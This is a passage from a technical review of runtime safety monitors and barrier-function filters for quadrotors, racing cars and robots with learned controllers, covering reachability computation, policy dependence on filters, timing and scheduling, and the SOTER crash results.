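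| 4 per second | 4 m | 11.8 m/s² |

Gains of 2 only just suit this drone. With gains of 4, it would start braking too late, when the obstacle was closer than the 5.33 metres it needs to stop. With gains of 1, it would slow down much earlier than necessary. Even with suitable gains, an obstacle that comes into view late or a gust from behind can put the drone in a state where the program has no solution. Several obstacles together can also leave the program without a solution, even when none would alone. In a narrowing gap, for example, avoiding each side may require the drone to accelerate towards the other.

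In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) measured the effect in simulation, using the same gains of 2. A conventional tracking controller followed a path that ran through two of the three obstacles, and the filter had to steer the drone round them. When acceleration was limited to 0.75 m/s² along each axis, the program always had a solution and the drone kept the required clearance. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the program had no solution at 352 time steps, and the drone passed within 0.3 metres of an obstacle's centre, well inside the obstacle. This run also had the smallest tracking error of the series, because the drone followed its path instead of avoiding the obstacles.

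The outcome depends heavily on what the software does when it finds no solution. In that case, Rahmadiansah's simulation applied the original command, reduced to the acceleration limit. In the wall example, this could cause a crash. If the learned controller commands 6 m/s² towards the wall and the software applies that single command for a tenth of a second, a drone that could have stopped in time will be 2.47 metres from the wall at 5.6 m/s and need 2.61 metres to stop.

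### Letting a backup policy define the safe set

A better barrier function takes the braking limit into account from the start. For the drone, one choice is the gap that would remain if it braked fully from now on, B = h − v²/2b, where b is the maximum braking deceleration. Its rate of change is −v − vu/b, so the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ −b + αbB/v.

When the drone is three metres from the wall and flying towards it at 5 m/s, B is 0.92 metres. With α = 2, the filter requires braking at 3.8 m/s², which the drone can deliver. The program has a solution whenever B is non-negative, because full braking keeps B constant and so meets the condition.

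Few vehicles have such a simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe an implicit alternative for when the safe set is hard to write down but a backup manoeuvre is known. The filter simulates the backup from the current state and checks that the whole predicted path is clear. To correct a command, it must also calculate how a small change in the current state would alter that path. This takes more computing than evaluating a formula, but nobody has to derive the recoverable set in advance.

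FastBridge uses this method on a quadrotor. Its backup policy brakes the drone to a hover and stays within the rotors' limits by design. Tscholl and colleagues prove that the backup command satisfies the barrier condition, provided that the simulated path is clear and settles into a hover with some margin. Like the Simplex architecture, the filter has a fallback controller, but it applies the backup command only when the program finds no solution.

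They tested the filter in four flights through a scene reconstructed from camera images as 87,356 small ellipsoids. The filter ran 20 times a second on a ground laptop that sent commands to the drone over Wi-Fi. Motion capture supplied the drone's position. The underlying controller was a conventional trajectory tracker. The drone stayed at least 16.7 centimetres clear of the obstacles, and the program had a solution at 4,091 of 4,092 checks.

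The drone was outside the set of certified states at 2.8% of checks, mainly because its real motors and an 80-millisecond command delay did not match the model. These included the one check where the program had no solution, so the proof did not cover the only occasion when the fallback was needed. Padding around the obstacles absorbed the error and nothing went wrong, but a certificate is least likely to hold in the unusual states where the program fails.

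### Filters that revise their model in flight

Every barrier condition uses a model to predict how h will change, so a sudden gust or a new payload can make a permitted command unsafe. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by keeping a large bank of candidate models, each with different wind, drag or payload. At every step, the filter compares each model's predictions over the last few steps with what happened. It then enforces the barrier condition for the best-fitting model or, more cautiously, for all models whose errors are nearly as small.

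In simulation, a quadrotor carrying 30% extra mass had to fly through five gates while the wind reversed direction three times. The new filter succeeded from all 26 starting points. Three filters that estimate disturbances continuously succeeded from 88%, 62% and 62% of them. With a filter designed for the worst wind, the quadrotor never collided, but only because it climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and did not return. The comparison somewhat favours the new filter, since its bank included the payload while the continuous estimators modelled only external forces. Every collision with those estimators followed the sequence described above, in which the program had no solution and the software applied the original command.

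The researchers also flew the filter on a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized quadrotor, with a bank of 250,000 possible horizontal forces. In eight flights past an obstacle, with a fan blowing towards the obstacle, the drone never entered the forbidden zone. With a fixed model in the filter, it entered the zone in six of eight flights. The adaptive filter also coped with a payload swinging on a rope, which the researchers then cut in flight. The guarantee holds only if the filter always enforces at least one model from the bank whose predictions about h are no more optimistic than reality. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose how many models to enforce by experiment, so they cannot be sure that this condition is met.

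They also tried the method on a small race car, using 10,000 candidate models of tyre stiffness and friction and building the barrier conditions into the car's planning controller instead of a separate filter. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres, but crashed when it used a fixed model identified on rubber tyres.

### Chattering and its remedies

A filter should produce less chatter than a switch between two controllers, because its correction shrinks to zero as the learned command approaches the permitted limit. Hobbs and colleagues list smooth modification as one advantage of barrier methods. But the limit depends on measurements. Under u ≤ 4h − 4v, a speed error of 0.1 m/s shifts the limit by 0.4 m/s², and gains of 4 would double that. If the error changes sign from one check to the next, so does the shift. The command can jump further when the program has no solution.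 Software that applies the learned command in those cases may alternate between hard braking and full acceleration.

Lower gains reduce the effect of noise but make the filter intervene earlier. Smoothing the measurements also helps, though it adds delay. A designer can smooth the learned command too, but only before it reaches the filter, because smoothing the filter's output could turn a permitted command into a forbidden one. Liu and colleagues obtain thrust by integrating twice, which also keeps it from changing abruptly.

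The choice of barrier function also matters. Tscholl and colleagues compared a filter based on distance to the obstacle with one that reacts earlier because it also considers whether the drone is heading for the obstacle. In simulation, the second filter reduced average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by 47%. When the drone reached the goal with both filters, its paths were 15% longer with the second. Both filters corrected conventional controllers, so the comparison does not show how either would handle a jittery neural network.

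### Do these results carry over to learned controllers?

None of the four studies filtered a learned controller in its quadrotor tests. Liu and colleagues write that their filter works with any controller, which is mathematically correct as long as the program always has a solution and the model is accurate.

The flight results carry over less well to learned controllers. How often the program has no solution depends on the states the controller reaches, and a policy that flies faster or more erratically than a conventional tracker may reach difficult states more often. Such a policy would also widen the gap between commanded and achieved acceleration. In Rahmadiansah's and AL-Sunni's simulations, the original controller took over when the program failed. This is risky even with a conventional controller, and more so with a network, whose command in an unfamiliar state could be anything.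 FastBridge should transfer better because its fallback does not depend on the original controller, although 2.8% of its checks went uncertified even in fairly orderly flight.

An earlier demonstration, *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024), did use neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it. A quadrotor in a cage then imitated the spacecraft's motion at reduced scale. A barrier filter, which was not used in training, kept the spacecraft within speed and distance limits. Its collision constraint compares the approach speed with the highest speed from which the spacecraft could still stop in time, much like B above.

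In most of the flights, the network and the filter took their input from a simulated spacecraft, and the quadrotor only followed the spacecraft's path. In one of these flights, the filter often intervened to enforce speed limits, and the spacecraft used less fuel but did not inspect every point. Only one flight used the quadrotor's measured position with both a network and the filter. Measurement noise pushed the path towards the wall of the cage, and a separate filter, based on the quadrotor's own dynamics, prevented a collision. That second filter comes closest in the study to a monitor protecting a real drone from a learned controller.

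Two other flights show the effect of noisy measurements. When Dunlap and colleagues fed measured positions to a network with the spacecraft filter switched off, its thrust commands chattered considerably. A filter would not necessarily stop the chatter, because it passes on any command that meets its constraints, even a jittery one. In the other flight, a conventional controller was set to steer toward a collision while the filter used measured positions. The spacecraft crossed the safety boundary slightly and then settled close to it. It recovered because −αh is positive when h is negative, so the barrier condition requires h to rise.

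### Whether a policy comes to depend on its filter

Engineers can also run the filter during training to prevent crashes while the policy learns by trial and error, but the policy may learn to rely on it. If a drone's policy commands full speed towards a wall and the filter brakes, the drone moves exactly as it would have if the policy had braked. The reward is the same in both cases, so training does not teach the policy to brake.

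In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this by training 880 policies on a simulated pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They evaluated each policy with its monitor on and off, and called it dependent if its performance dropped sharply without the monitor. The table shows success rates for one training algorithm, PPO, with a Simplex monitor that simulates its fallback. In half the configurations, the policy received a small penalty for every override during training.

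| Task | Penalty for overrides | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some policies became dependent on the monitor and others did not, even when they differed only in the random numbers used in training. Penalising overrides made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. This agrees with Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment, in which every network that learned from the fallback's commands in place of its own rejected ones remained unsafe. Policies trained with barrier filters succeeded earlier in training than those trained with Simplex monitors, but needed more practice to earn high rewards. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that constant small corrections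 limit what a policy can explore. The most reliable method was to train without a monitor and penalise actual safety violations, which is practical only in simulation.

A policy that depends on the filter can be unsafe even if the filter is always running, because the filter can fail to find a solution. If the software then hands control to the policy, the vehicle relies on a controller that may never have learned to brake. Designers can check for this dependence beforehand with little effort by comparing performance in simulation with the filter on and off.

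More recent evidence is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the monitor and its penalty, the quadrotor policy left shorter intervals between commands (0.222 seconds instead of 0.281), and one measure of its deviation tripled. The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it does not show whether training with the monitor had improved the policy or the monitor was compensating for the policy's poor commands. In a variant of the pendulum task with a fixed interval, the monitor intervened at 80.6% of steps, so the learned policy was in control less than a fifth of the time.

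## Predicting danger on a small onboard computer

A monitor judges a command by predicting where the vehicle could be a moment later, and it has to finish the prediction before the vehicle gets there. For a drone flying straight at a wall, a formula is enough. A vehicle that turns, slips and measures its position imperfectly could end up in many places, so the monitor needs the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could occupy within a given time, allowing for bounded uncertainty. Computers can rarely calculate this set exactly, so they calculate a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it.

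### Boxes that are too large

The simplest such set is a box, which needs only a lowest and a highest value for each state variable. Suppose a drone is flying at 8 m/s and accelerating at 6 m/s², and the monitor must calculate how far it could travel in one second. The true answer is 11 metres. A box method divides the second into steps and assumes that the drone flies each step at the highest speed it could reach during that step. With one step, that speed is 14 m/s, so the estimate is 14 metres. Two steps give 12.5 metres and four give 11.75. Halving the step length halves the error but doubles the computation.

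The result is never too small, so if the model is right, a coarse calculation can cause a false override but not a missed hazard. If the wall is 12 metres away, the one-step calculation predicts a possible collision within the second and the four-step calculation does not. An approximation of the recoverable set R, by contrast, may leave out states but must not add any. Both approximations make the monitor override earlier than necessary.

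The box also grows because the drone's future motion is uncertain, which no finer calculation can change. If the monitor knows the drone's position to within 5 centimetres and its speed to within 0.1 m/s, and wind can accelerate it by up to 1 m/s² in either direction, the range of possible positions after t seconds is 0.1 + 0.2t + t² metres wide. That is 13 centimetres after a tenth of a second, 1.3 metres after one second and 4.5 metres after two.

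Rotation adds its own error. The smallest upright box that holds a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. If the next step starts from that box, it includes states the vehicle could not have reached, and another turn doubles the area again. After eight such steps the square is back in its original position, but the box has 256 times the square's area. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and it is one reason designers keep the horizon (how far ahead the monitor looks) short. But the horizon can't be much shorter than the time the vehicle needs to stop, which is 1.33 seconds for a drone braking from 8 m/s at 6 m/s².

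### Calculating beforehand or in operation

Engineers can avoid the time pressure by computing the recoverable states before deployment and storing the result, so the monitor only has to look up the current state. The usual method divides the range of each state variable into intervals, forming a grid, and stores a value for every cell. With 100 intervals per variable, a quadrotor's grid has 10²⁴ cells, which would fill a trillion one-terabyte drives at one byte per cell.

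Grids are practical only when the problem has few variables. With 100 divisions per variable, Fisac and colleagues' two-variable problem needs only 10,000 cells. A three-variable problem needs a million, which at one byte per cell is more than a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of memory can hold.

A stored answer must also hold in every condition the vehicle may meet, so including one strong gust or sharp bend in the operational domain shrinks the recoverable set everywhere. A calculation made during operation needs to cover only the current state and conditions, but the onboard computer has to finish it within every decision period.

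### An algorithm that can stop at any time

One way to fit the calculation into a fixed period is an anytime algorithm, which produces a rough but valid answer quickly and refines it for as long as time allows. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a monitor of this kind for the F1/10, a racing car one-tenth the size of a real one. In each decision period, the monitor takes the proposed command, assumes that the car will hold it for one second, and works as follows:

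1. Divide the second into ten steps and calculate a box for each.
2. Check whether any box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted boxes of another car.
3. Measure how long this took and assume that the next pass will take twice as long, plus a margin.
4. If enough time is left, halve the step and repeat. Otherwise, return the latest result.

The boxes of every completed pass contain all the outcomes the model allows, so if a pass has no overlap, the command causes no collision within the second. An overlap may be real or may result from coarse boxes, and a finer pass can settle which. More computing time therefore reduces false overrides but is not needed for safety. In the drone example, ten steps would overestimate the distance by 30 centimetres, and the fifth pass, with 160 steps, would overestimate it by about 2 centimetres.

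The algorithm never acts on an unfinished pass, because the missing boxes might be the ones that overlap an obstacle. Musau and colleagues therefore accepted that a pass would sometimes run past its time limit.

### A racing car with a camera network

Musau and colleagues tested a learned controller, a neural network that turned camera images into steering commands. They had trained it to imitate a conventional path follower on a track without obstacles. They also tested the path follower itself and a gap follower, which steers towards the widest opening its laser scanner detects. The fallback was a slower version of the gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped within half a metre of an obstacle. After an override, the original controller had to propose safe commands for 1.5 seconds before it regained control.

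They simulated each controller in 12 set-ups, which differed in speed (0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s), in the number of opposing cars and in whether there were obstacles on the track. Each set-up had five one-minute runs. Converted from percentages, the numbers of runs with a collision were:

| Controller | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
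| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor greatly reduced the network's collisions but did not make it safe. At 1.5 m/s with two opponents and obstacles, the car still collided in four out of five runs. The gap follower collided more often with the monitor than without it. All ten of its collisions under the monitor happened at 0.5 m/s with two opponents, where it had not collided on its own. Musau and colleagues write that collisions decreased for this controller too, but their table shows an increase, which they do not discuss. One possible cause is that the fallback drove at 0.3 m/s among opponents driving at 0.5 m/s.

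These collisions could have happened even if the boxes were correct, because Musau and colleagues had not verified the fallback, so the third premise was an assumption. The monitor also checks only whether the learned command would cause a collision within a second, whereas the switching rule described earlier checks whether the fallback could still prevent one afterwards. For stationary obstacles, a one-second horizon roughly covers both checks, because the car can stop within that time from 1.5 m/s. For moving obstacles, the predictions were based on opponents keeping their speed and direction, so they did not cover a car that suddenly swerved. Musau and colleagues eliminated all collisions in later experiments by using a much longer horizon, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

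The researchers ran over 6,000 more one-minute simulations to measure how uncertainty affects the monitor. They let the constants in the car's model vary by a given percentage and recorded the size of the reachable set and how often the camera network stayed in control. In half the set-ups below, the monitor received the car's exact position. In the others, it had to allow for all of the many candidate positions produced by a particle filter (a standard method of estimating position).

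| Uncertainty in constants | Exact position: set size | Exact position: network in control | Estimated position: set size | Estimated position: network in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 80% | 10.2 | 77% |
| 15% | 10.6 | 76% | 20.3 | 65% |
| 30% | 24.1 | 45% | 34.4 | 42% |
| 45% | 47.7 | 38% | 2,443 | 2% |

The sizes are sums over overlapping boxes, so only their growth is meaningful. When the position was known exactly, the set could more than triple with little effect, presumably because the track still had room for it. Once the boxes reached the walls, the monitor overrode the network more and more often. With 45% uncertainty and an estimated position, it blocked the network almost completely.

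Musau and colleagues measured the monitor's computing times on the real car, which carried a Jetson TX2, a small computer with a graphics processor. The monitor could use 25 milliseconds of every 50 and took 9 to 10 on average. At 1 m/s, the longest check in each one-minute run averaged 31.6 milliseconds, so some checks exceeded the limit. They reported only observed times because they considered a worst-case execution time too difficult to derive for a car running ordinary Linux.

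### Two quadrotors sent to the same point

A monitor can predict the result of switching to the fallback instead of the result of following the learned command, as the filter in FastBridge does. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan) uses reachable sets to do this for two quadrotors that must not collide.

A full description of two quadrotors takes 24 numbers. Llanes and colleagues reduced these to eight by keeping both vehicles in one vertical plane and recording only their relative position. They also assumed that each quadrotor turns at exactly the commanded rate, since its flight controller adjusts this rate much faster than anything else changes. The remaining eight numbers are four velocities, two roll angles, and the horizontal and vertical distances between the vehicles. A grid would still need 10¹⁶ cells, so they calculated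 the reachable set in flight.

The method follows only two opposite corners of the box. For each variable, a formula derived beforehand gives the fastest possible increase at the upper limit and the fastest possible decrease at the lower one. In the drone example, the furthest possible position advances at the highest possible speed and the nearest at the lowest. A single simulation of 16 numbers produces a box that contains every outcome the model allows.

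The fallback moves the quadrotors towards a fixed separation, one metre horizontally and one metre vertically, as if a damped spring connected them. Llanes and colleagues had shown that the fallback keeps the quadrotors safe within a small region around this formation. If the whole box lies within that region at some moment in the next second, the fallback can still bring them to safety. If the margin becomes too small, a barrier quadratic program corrects the commands.

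To make the test fast enough, the monitor examines only nine moments of the second, most of them close to the one that gave the best margin in the previous cycle. It also tests only the corners of each box, because the region's shape guarantees that the worst point is a corner. A box with eight variables has 256 corners, but each extra variable doubles the number, so 24 variables would give almost 17 million.

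In the flight test, a deliberately unsafe controller sent both quadrotors to the same point, and the monitor kept them apart. The monitor ran 100 times a second on each vehicle's onboard Jetson TX2, and a cycle most often took between 2.5 and 3.0 milliseconds. The controller was not learned, and motion-capture cameras supplied the positions.

The guarantee allowed for almost no disturbance. Llanes and colleagues assumed unmodelled accelerations of at most 0.0000005 m/s² horizontally and 0.0001 m/s² vertically, limits that almost any movement of air would exceed. Fisac and colleagues had allowed 1.5 m/s² for their quadrotor. The flight is therefore better evidence of the method's speed than of its robustness. The method should be just as fast with more realistic limits, because the simulation takes as long for a large box as for a small one. But a larger box might not fit into the safe region,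 and the monitor would then intervene earlier or find no safe option.

### Regions calculated beforehand and combined in operation

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, the group behind the delivery robot with the 12.45-second wait, later divided the work between design and operation in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They again required the robot to stay within one metre of its path, and they described its state by its distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The states from which the fallback can recover also depend on how sharply the path bends, so they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and calculated a separate recoverable region for each.

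The calculation starts with a small core region around the path, where Jäger and colleagues proved that the fallback reduces any error at every curvature considered. It then divides the remaining states into cells and predicts the fallback's behaviour from each. A cell counts as recoverable if every predicted trajectory enters the core region within 3.5 seconds while staying within the one-metre limit. If the test fails, the program splits the cell and tests the parts separately. The predictions use polynomials with an error margin instead of boxes, because the wrapping effect is smaller for curved shapes. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback.

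In operation, the monitor estimates how the path will bend during a possible recovery and selects the regions for those curvatures. It lets the learned controller continue only if the robot's predicted state lies in all of them. On a gentle stretch of path, the robot therefore does not have to keep the margin that a sharp bend would require. This benefit depends on the curvature estimate, which the monitor makes by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. If it uses many points to suppress noise, it can underestimate a sudden bend and select a region that is too large.

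Jäger and colleagues also gave the robot two fallbacks, a slower one that recovers from more states and a faster one that recovers sooner. The learned controller may continue if either fallback could rescue the robot. The fallback now returns control once the robot is in the core region, instead of after a fixed waiting time.

In an idealised simulation that matched the model, looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within a metre of its path in all 4,000 runs, even though the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. With the same setting, the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 metres from circular paths. The model assumed the robot turns exactly as commanded, but a real robot slips and reacts late. Looking ten periods ahead still led to three violations when both fallbacks were in use. With 15 periods, the robot stayed within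 0.69 metres of its path in every test. The researchers therefore found the safe setting by trial and error, and the proof covers only the idealised robot.

The researchers then drove the robot along an urban test track three times using a neural network trained to imitate recorded human driving (behavioural cloning). The monitor looked 12 periods ahead. Apart from overrides at the start and end of the track, which the researchers excluded, it intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. They report no runs without the monitor, so it is unclear whether the network alone would have broken the limit.

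Jäger and colleagues measured how long the monitor took to make each decision in the tests on circular paths, not in those three runs. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. They call the maximum the worst case, but it is only the longest time they observed, and they say the gap between it and the average needs further study. The robot's Intel i7 processor is also much more powerful than the computers most small drones carry.

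### A network small enough to test beforehand

On the smallest processors, engineers may prefer to make the learned controller itself trustworthy. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each, to control a quadrotor's four rotors directly. The quadrotor's flight controller, an STM32F427, runs at 180 MHz and has 256 kilobytes of memory.

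Their training method repeatedly changes the network's weights at random and moves them in the directions that improve performance and safety. It then tests the network in randomly chosen simulated flights. If a flight fails, the method adds it to the training set and starts again. A network passes when the tests show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of flights would break a safety limit or fall short of a minimum performance. A simple version of such a test needs 459 flights in a row without a failure. A 1% failure rate is a weak standard compared with the one in a billion per flight hour that commercial aviation requires.

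Cao and colleagues timed the networks on another microcontroller, a 128 MHz Nordic nRF54L15. The quadrotor networks took only 0.019 to 0.259 milliseconds per command and needed at most 7.5 kilobytes for their program and weights. Each network's time hardly varied, because a network of fixed size performs the same operations whatever its input.

This approach makes the policy itself safe, as far as the tests can show, whereas a monitor is added in case the policy is unsafe. In real flights, the type of network that worked alone flew its course successfully, while the type that added corrections to a conventional controller crashed at both control rates, even though it had passed the simulated tests more often. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to differences between the real quadrotor and the model used by the conventional controller. They did not run a monitor that could have intervened,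 but the networks leave the processor idle more than 97% of the time, which could be enough for a simple one.

### Monitors whose needs are known before take-off

Some monitors make no predictions, and their memory and computing time are much easier to limit. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) presents one for superARTIS, a large unmanned helicopter operated by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Engineers use a language called RTLola to write the conditions that the monitor checks. One rule triggers an alarm if the satellite receiver and the acceleration sensors disagree about the helicopter's position by more than half a metre, and another triggers one if the helicopter leaves its permitted area.

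Software tools translate these rules into a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose wiring engineers can configure. The language allows only calculations that need a fixed amount of memory, so the tools can work out before the flight whether the chip is large and fast enough. None of the three sets of rules needed more than 600 bytes of memory, and the design software estimated peak power at about 2.1 watts or less. The circuit runs in parallel with the flight computer and takes none of its processor time.

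Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded data before any flight test. It detected all 12 boundary crossings in a recording of an earlier mission. In a second recording, made while people pushed an aircraft around an enclosed yard, it reported 113 problems with the satellite data and 36 disagreements between sensors. These checks help with the first premise because they reveal when the vehicle's estimate of its own state is unreliable. But the monitor only raises alarms, and its boundary rule reports a crossing only after it has happened. To prevent crossings, the system would also need to predict them and have a fallback.

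### Costs and guarantees compared

The times in the table are measured averages, typical values or longest observed values, and none is a proved upper bound. The tools determine the memory figures before the system runs, and for RTLola they also check in advance that the circuit is fast enough. RTLola's power figure is an estimate from the design software.

| Method | Hardware | Rate | Cost | Guarantee |
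|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime boxes (Musau and colleagues) | Jetson TX2 | 20 per second | 9–10 ms on average; longest time per run averaged up to 31.6 ms | Boxes contain every outcome in the model; fallback unverified |
| Boxes for the fallback (Llanes and colleagues) | Jetson TX2 | 100 per second | Most often 2.5–3.0 ms | No collision in the model, with almost no disturbance |
| Stored regions (Jäger and colleagues) | Intel i7-12700TE | 20 per second | 0.028 ms on average, 4.13 ms longest observed; about 100 minutes beforehand | Recovery in an idealised model; look-ahead time found by trial |
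| Micro Neural Policies, no monitor (Cao and colleagues) | nRF54L15 for timing, STM32F427 for flight | 50 or 100 per second | 0.019–0.259 ms on average; up to 7.5 kB for program and weights | At most 1% failures in simulation, with 99% confidence |
| RTLola, alarms only (Baumeister and colleagues) | FPGA on a Xilinx ZC702 board | Sensor data up to 100 times per second | Under 600 bytes; about 2.1 W at peak | Memory and time needs fixed before flight; no override |

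## Deadlines, delays and overrides that come too late

The computing times in the last comparison are only part of the reaction delay. If the total delay exceeds what the designers allowed for, the fourth premise fails even if the monitor decided correctly.

### Where the time goes

The monitor in the drone example allows for a delay of 0.1 seconds. The table uses illustrative figures to divide this allowance into six parts and to show how the total delay could reach 0.25 seconds in a bad case.

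| Part of the delay | Allowance | Bad occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor age | 15 ms | 35 ms |
| Wait for the next check | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Computation | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| Scheduling | 5 ms | 55 ms |
| Communication | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Actuator response | 15 ms | 20 ms |
| Total | 100 ms | 250 ms |

Sensor age is the time since the sensors took the measurement that the monitor is using. At 8 m/s, a position that is 15 milliseconds old is wrong by 12 centimetres. If measurements have timestamps, the estimator can correct for their age, although errors in the estimator's model of the drone limit how accurate the correction can be. When a measurement is lost, the next check has to use an older one.

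If a hazard appears just after a check, the wait for the next check can last a whole decision period, or two if the monitor misses a check. Computation time is how long the processor takes to make the prediction and compute the fallback's command. Scheduling delay is how long a program that is ready to run waits while the processor runs other programs.

Communication delay arises in the links between sensors, computers and motors. The 80-millisecond command delay in the FastBridge flights would use up most of this drone's delay allowance. The actuators add more delay because the drone has to tilt before it can brake.

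Adding up the longest delay of each part gives a cautious total, because the worst cases seldom coincide. But they can have a common cause, such as an overloaded processor that holds up the sensor software, the monitor and the fallback at once.

By the formula derived earlier, a monitor that allows 0.1 seconds for delay overrides the controller 6.99 metres from the wall. Suppose the real delay is 0.25 seconds and the learned controller keeps accelerating during it. The drone travels 2.19 metres and reaches 9.5 m/s before it begins to brake. It then needs 7.52 metres to stop but has only 4.81, so it hits the wall at about 5.7 m/s. The monitor would have had to override at 9.71 metres to prevent the crash.

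Even a small overrun sharply raises the impact speed. If the override is 10 milliseconds late, the drone hits the wall at 1.4 m/s, because braking removes the last of its speed over a very short distance.

### Why an average cannot support a guarantee

If a monitor runs 20 checks a second and misses its deadline in one check out of 10,000, it misses a deadline about every eight minutes, even if its average check takes only 10 milliseconds. The average is almost no help in predicting such delays. In the 2026 tests by Jäger and colleagues, for example, the longest decision took nearly 150 times as long as the average one. The longest time observed isn't a safe limit either, since the next run may take longer.

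A monitor that tests its prediction against every nearby obstacle has more to compute in a cluttered scene, where it is also more likely to need to override the controller. Missed deadlines and hazards can therefore coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

To guarantee that a monitor meets its deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take on given hardware. They derive it by limiting how many times each loop can repeat, finding the longest path through the program, and assuming that the processor runs each step as slowly as possible. This is feasible for a short program on a simple microcontroller. It is much harder on a computer where several cores compete for the same memory, and a program that searches for a solution may have no useful bound.

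A program with a known worst-case execution time may still have to wait for the processor. Schedulability analysis determines whether every program will finish before its deadline despite these waits. De Niz, Andersson and Moreno's *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* explains a common method, rate-monotonic scheduling, which gives higher priority to programs that run more often. Each program's share of the processor is its worst-case execution time divided by its period. If the shares add up to no more than 69%, a theorem by Liu and Layland guarantees that every program finishes before its next run is due.

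Suppose the drone's computer runs three programs.

| Program | Period | Worst-case execution time | Share of processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 5 ms | 1 ms | 20% |
| Learned controller | 20 ms | 4 ms | 20% |
| Monitor and fallback | 50 ms | 10 ms | 20% |

The total is 60%, so the set passes. A more exact calculation also gives the latest time at which each program can finish. If C is a program's own worst-case execution time, and Cⱼ and Tⱼ are the execution times and periods of the programs with higher priority, its longest response time R is the smallest solution of

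R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. For the monitor, this gives 10 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 18 milliseconds, because attitude control can interrupt it four times and the learned controller once. Scheduling has added 8 milliseconds.

If the 10 milliseconds were only an average and a check could take 30, the load would rise to 100% and the monitor might need 53 milliseconds, by which time its next check would already be late. An engineer who applied the theorem to the average would have wrongly concluded that the monitor always meets its deadlines, even though the theorem is correct. Deadlines can still be met at loads above 69%, but the engineer has to calculate the response times to find out.

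Another weakness in this example is that the learned controller has priority over the monitor simply because it runs more often. If a bug keeps the controller running for 40 milliseconds, the monitor has to wait. The priority order that Sha and colleagues suggested would prevent this.

### SOTER and its 34 crashes

The clearest evidence of what a late fallback can do comes from *SOTER* (2019), a framework for programming robots by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues. Programmers build a robot's software from periodic processes that exchange messages. For each untrusted component, they supply a fallback and a safety requirement, and SOTER's compiler generates the decision module that switches between the component and the fallback.

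The decision module runs once every decision period, Δ. It switches to the fallback if any sequence of commands could take the drone out of the safe set within the next two periods. The safe set corresponds to R in the earlier proof. The module must look two periods ahead because it and the fallback run as separate processes. A dangerous state may arise just after a check, so up to one period can pass before the next check and up to another before the fallback runs. With Δ = 0.1 seconds, the drone in the wall example would have to switch at 8.77 metres.

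The decision module returns control to the learned controller only when the drone reaches a smaller set, from which no commands could take it out of the safe set within two periods. The learned controller then keeps control for at least one period. Desai and colleagues also require that the fallback always reach this smaller set in a finite time, so that the mission can continue. In their drone tests, the module took and returned control at the same boundary, which could allow the chatter described earlier. They acknowledge that a short decision period can make switching more frequent.

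Their drone, a 3DR Iris quadrotor, patrolled a model city using three of these modules. One guarded the controller that flew the drone between waypoints, and another checked the planned route, because the researchers had planted bugs in the route planner. The third landed the drone if the greatest possible drain over the next two periods would leave its battery too low. Desai and colleagues proved that individually safe modules remain safe together if no two control the same output. They assumed accurate estimates of the drone's state, no wind, and only stationary obstacles that were already on the map.

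The untrusted flight controller came from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. It was fast but overshot its path at speed and could hit obstacles. The drone's average times over a course of four waypoints were:

| Controller | Average time |
|---|---|
| Untrusted controller alone | 10 s |
| Untrusted controller with monitor and fallback | 14 s |
| Fallback alone | 24 s |

The monitored drone therefore kept 10 of the 14 seconds that the untrusted controller gained over the fallback.

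In a longer test, the simulated drone flew to random locations for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. A fallback took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Desai and colleagues found that in every crash the decision module had switched to the fallback, but the operating system had not run it in time for the drone to recover. If the 109 successes and 34 crashes cover all the dangerous situations, nearly one override in four came too late.

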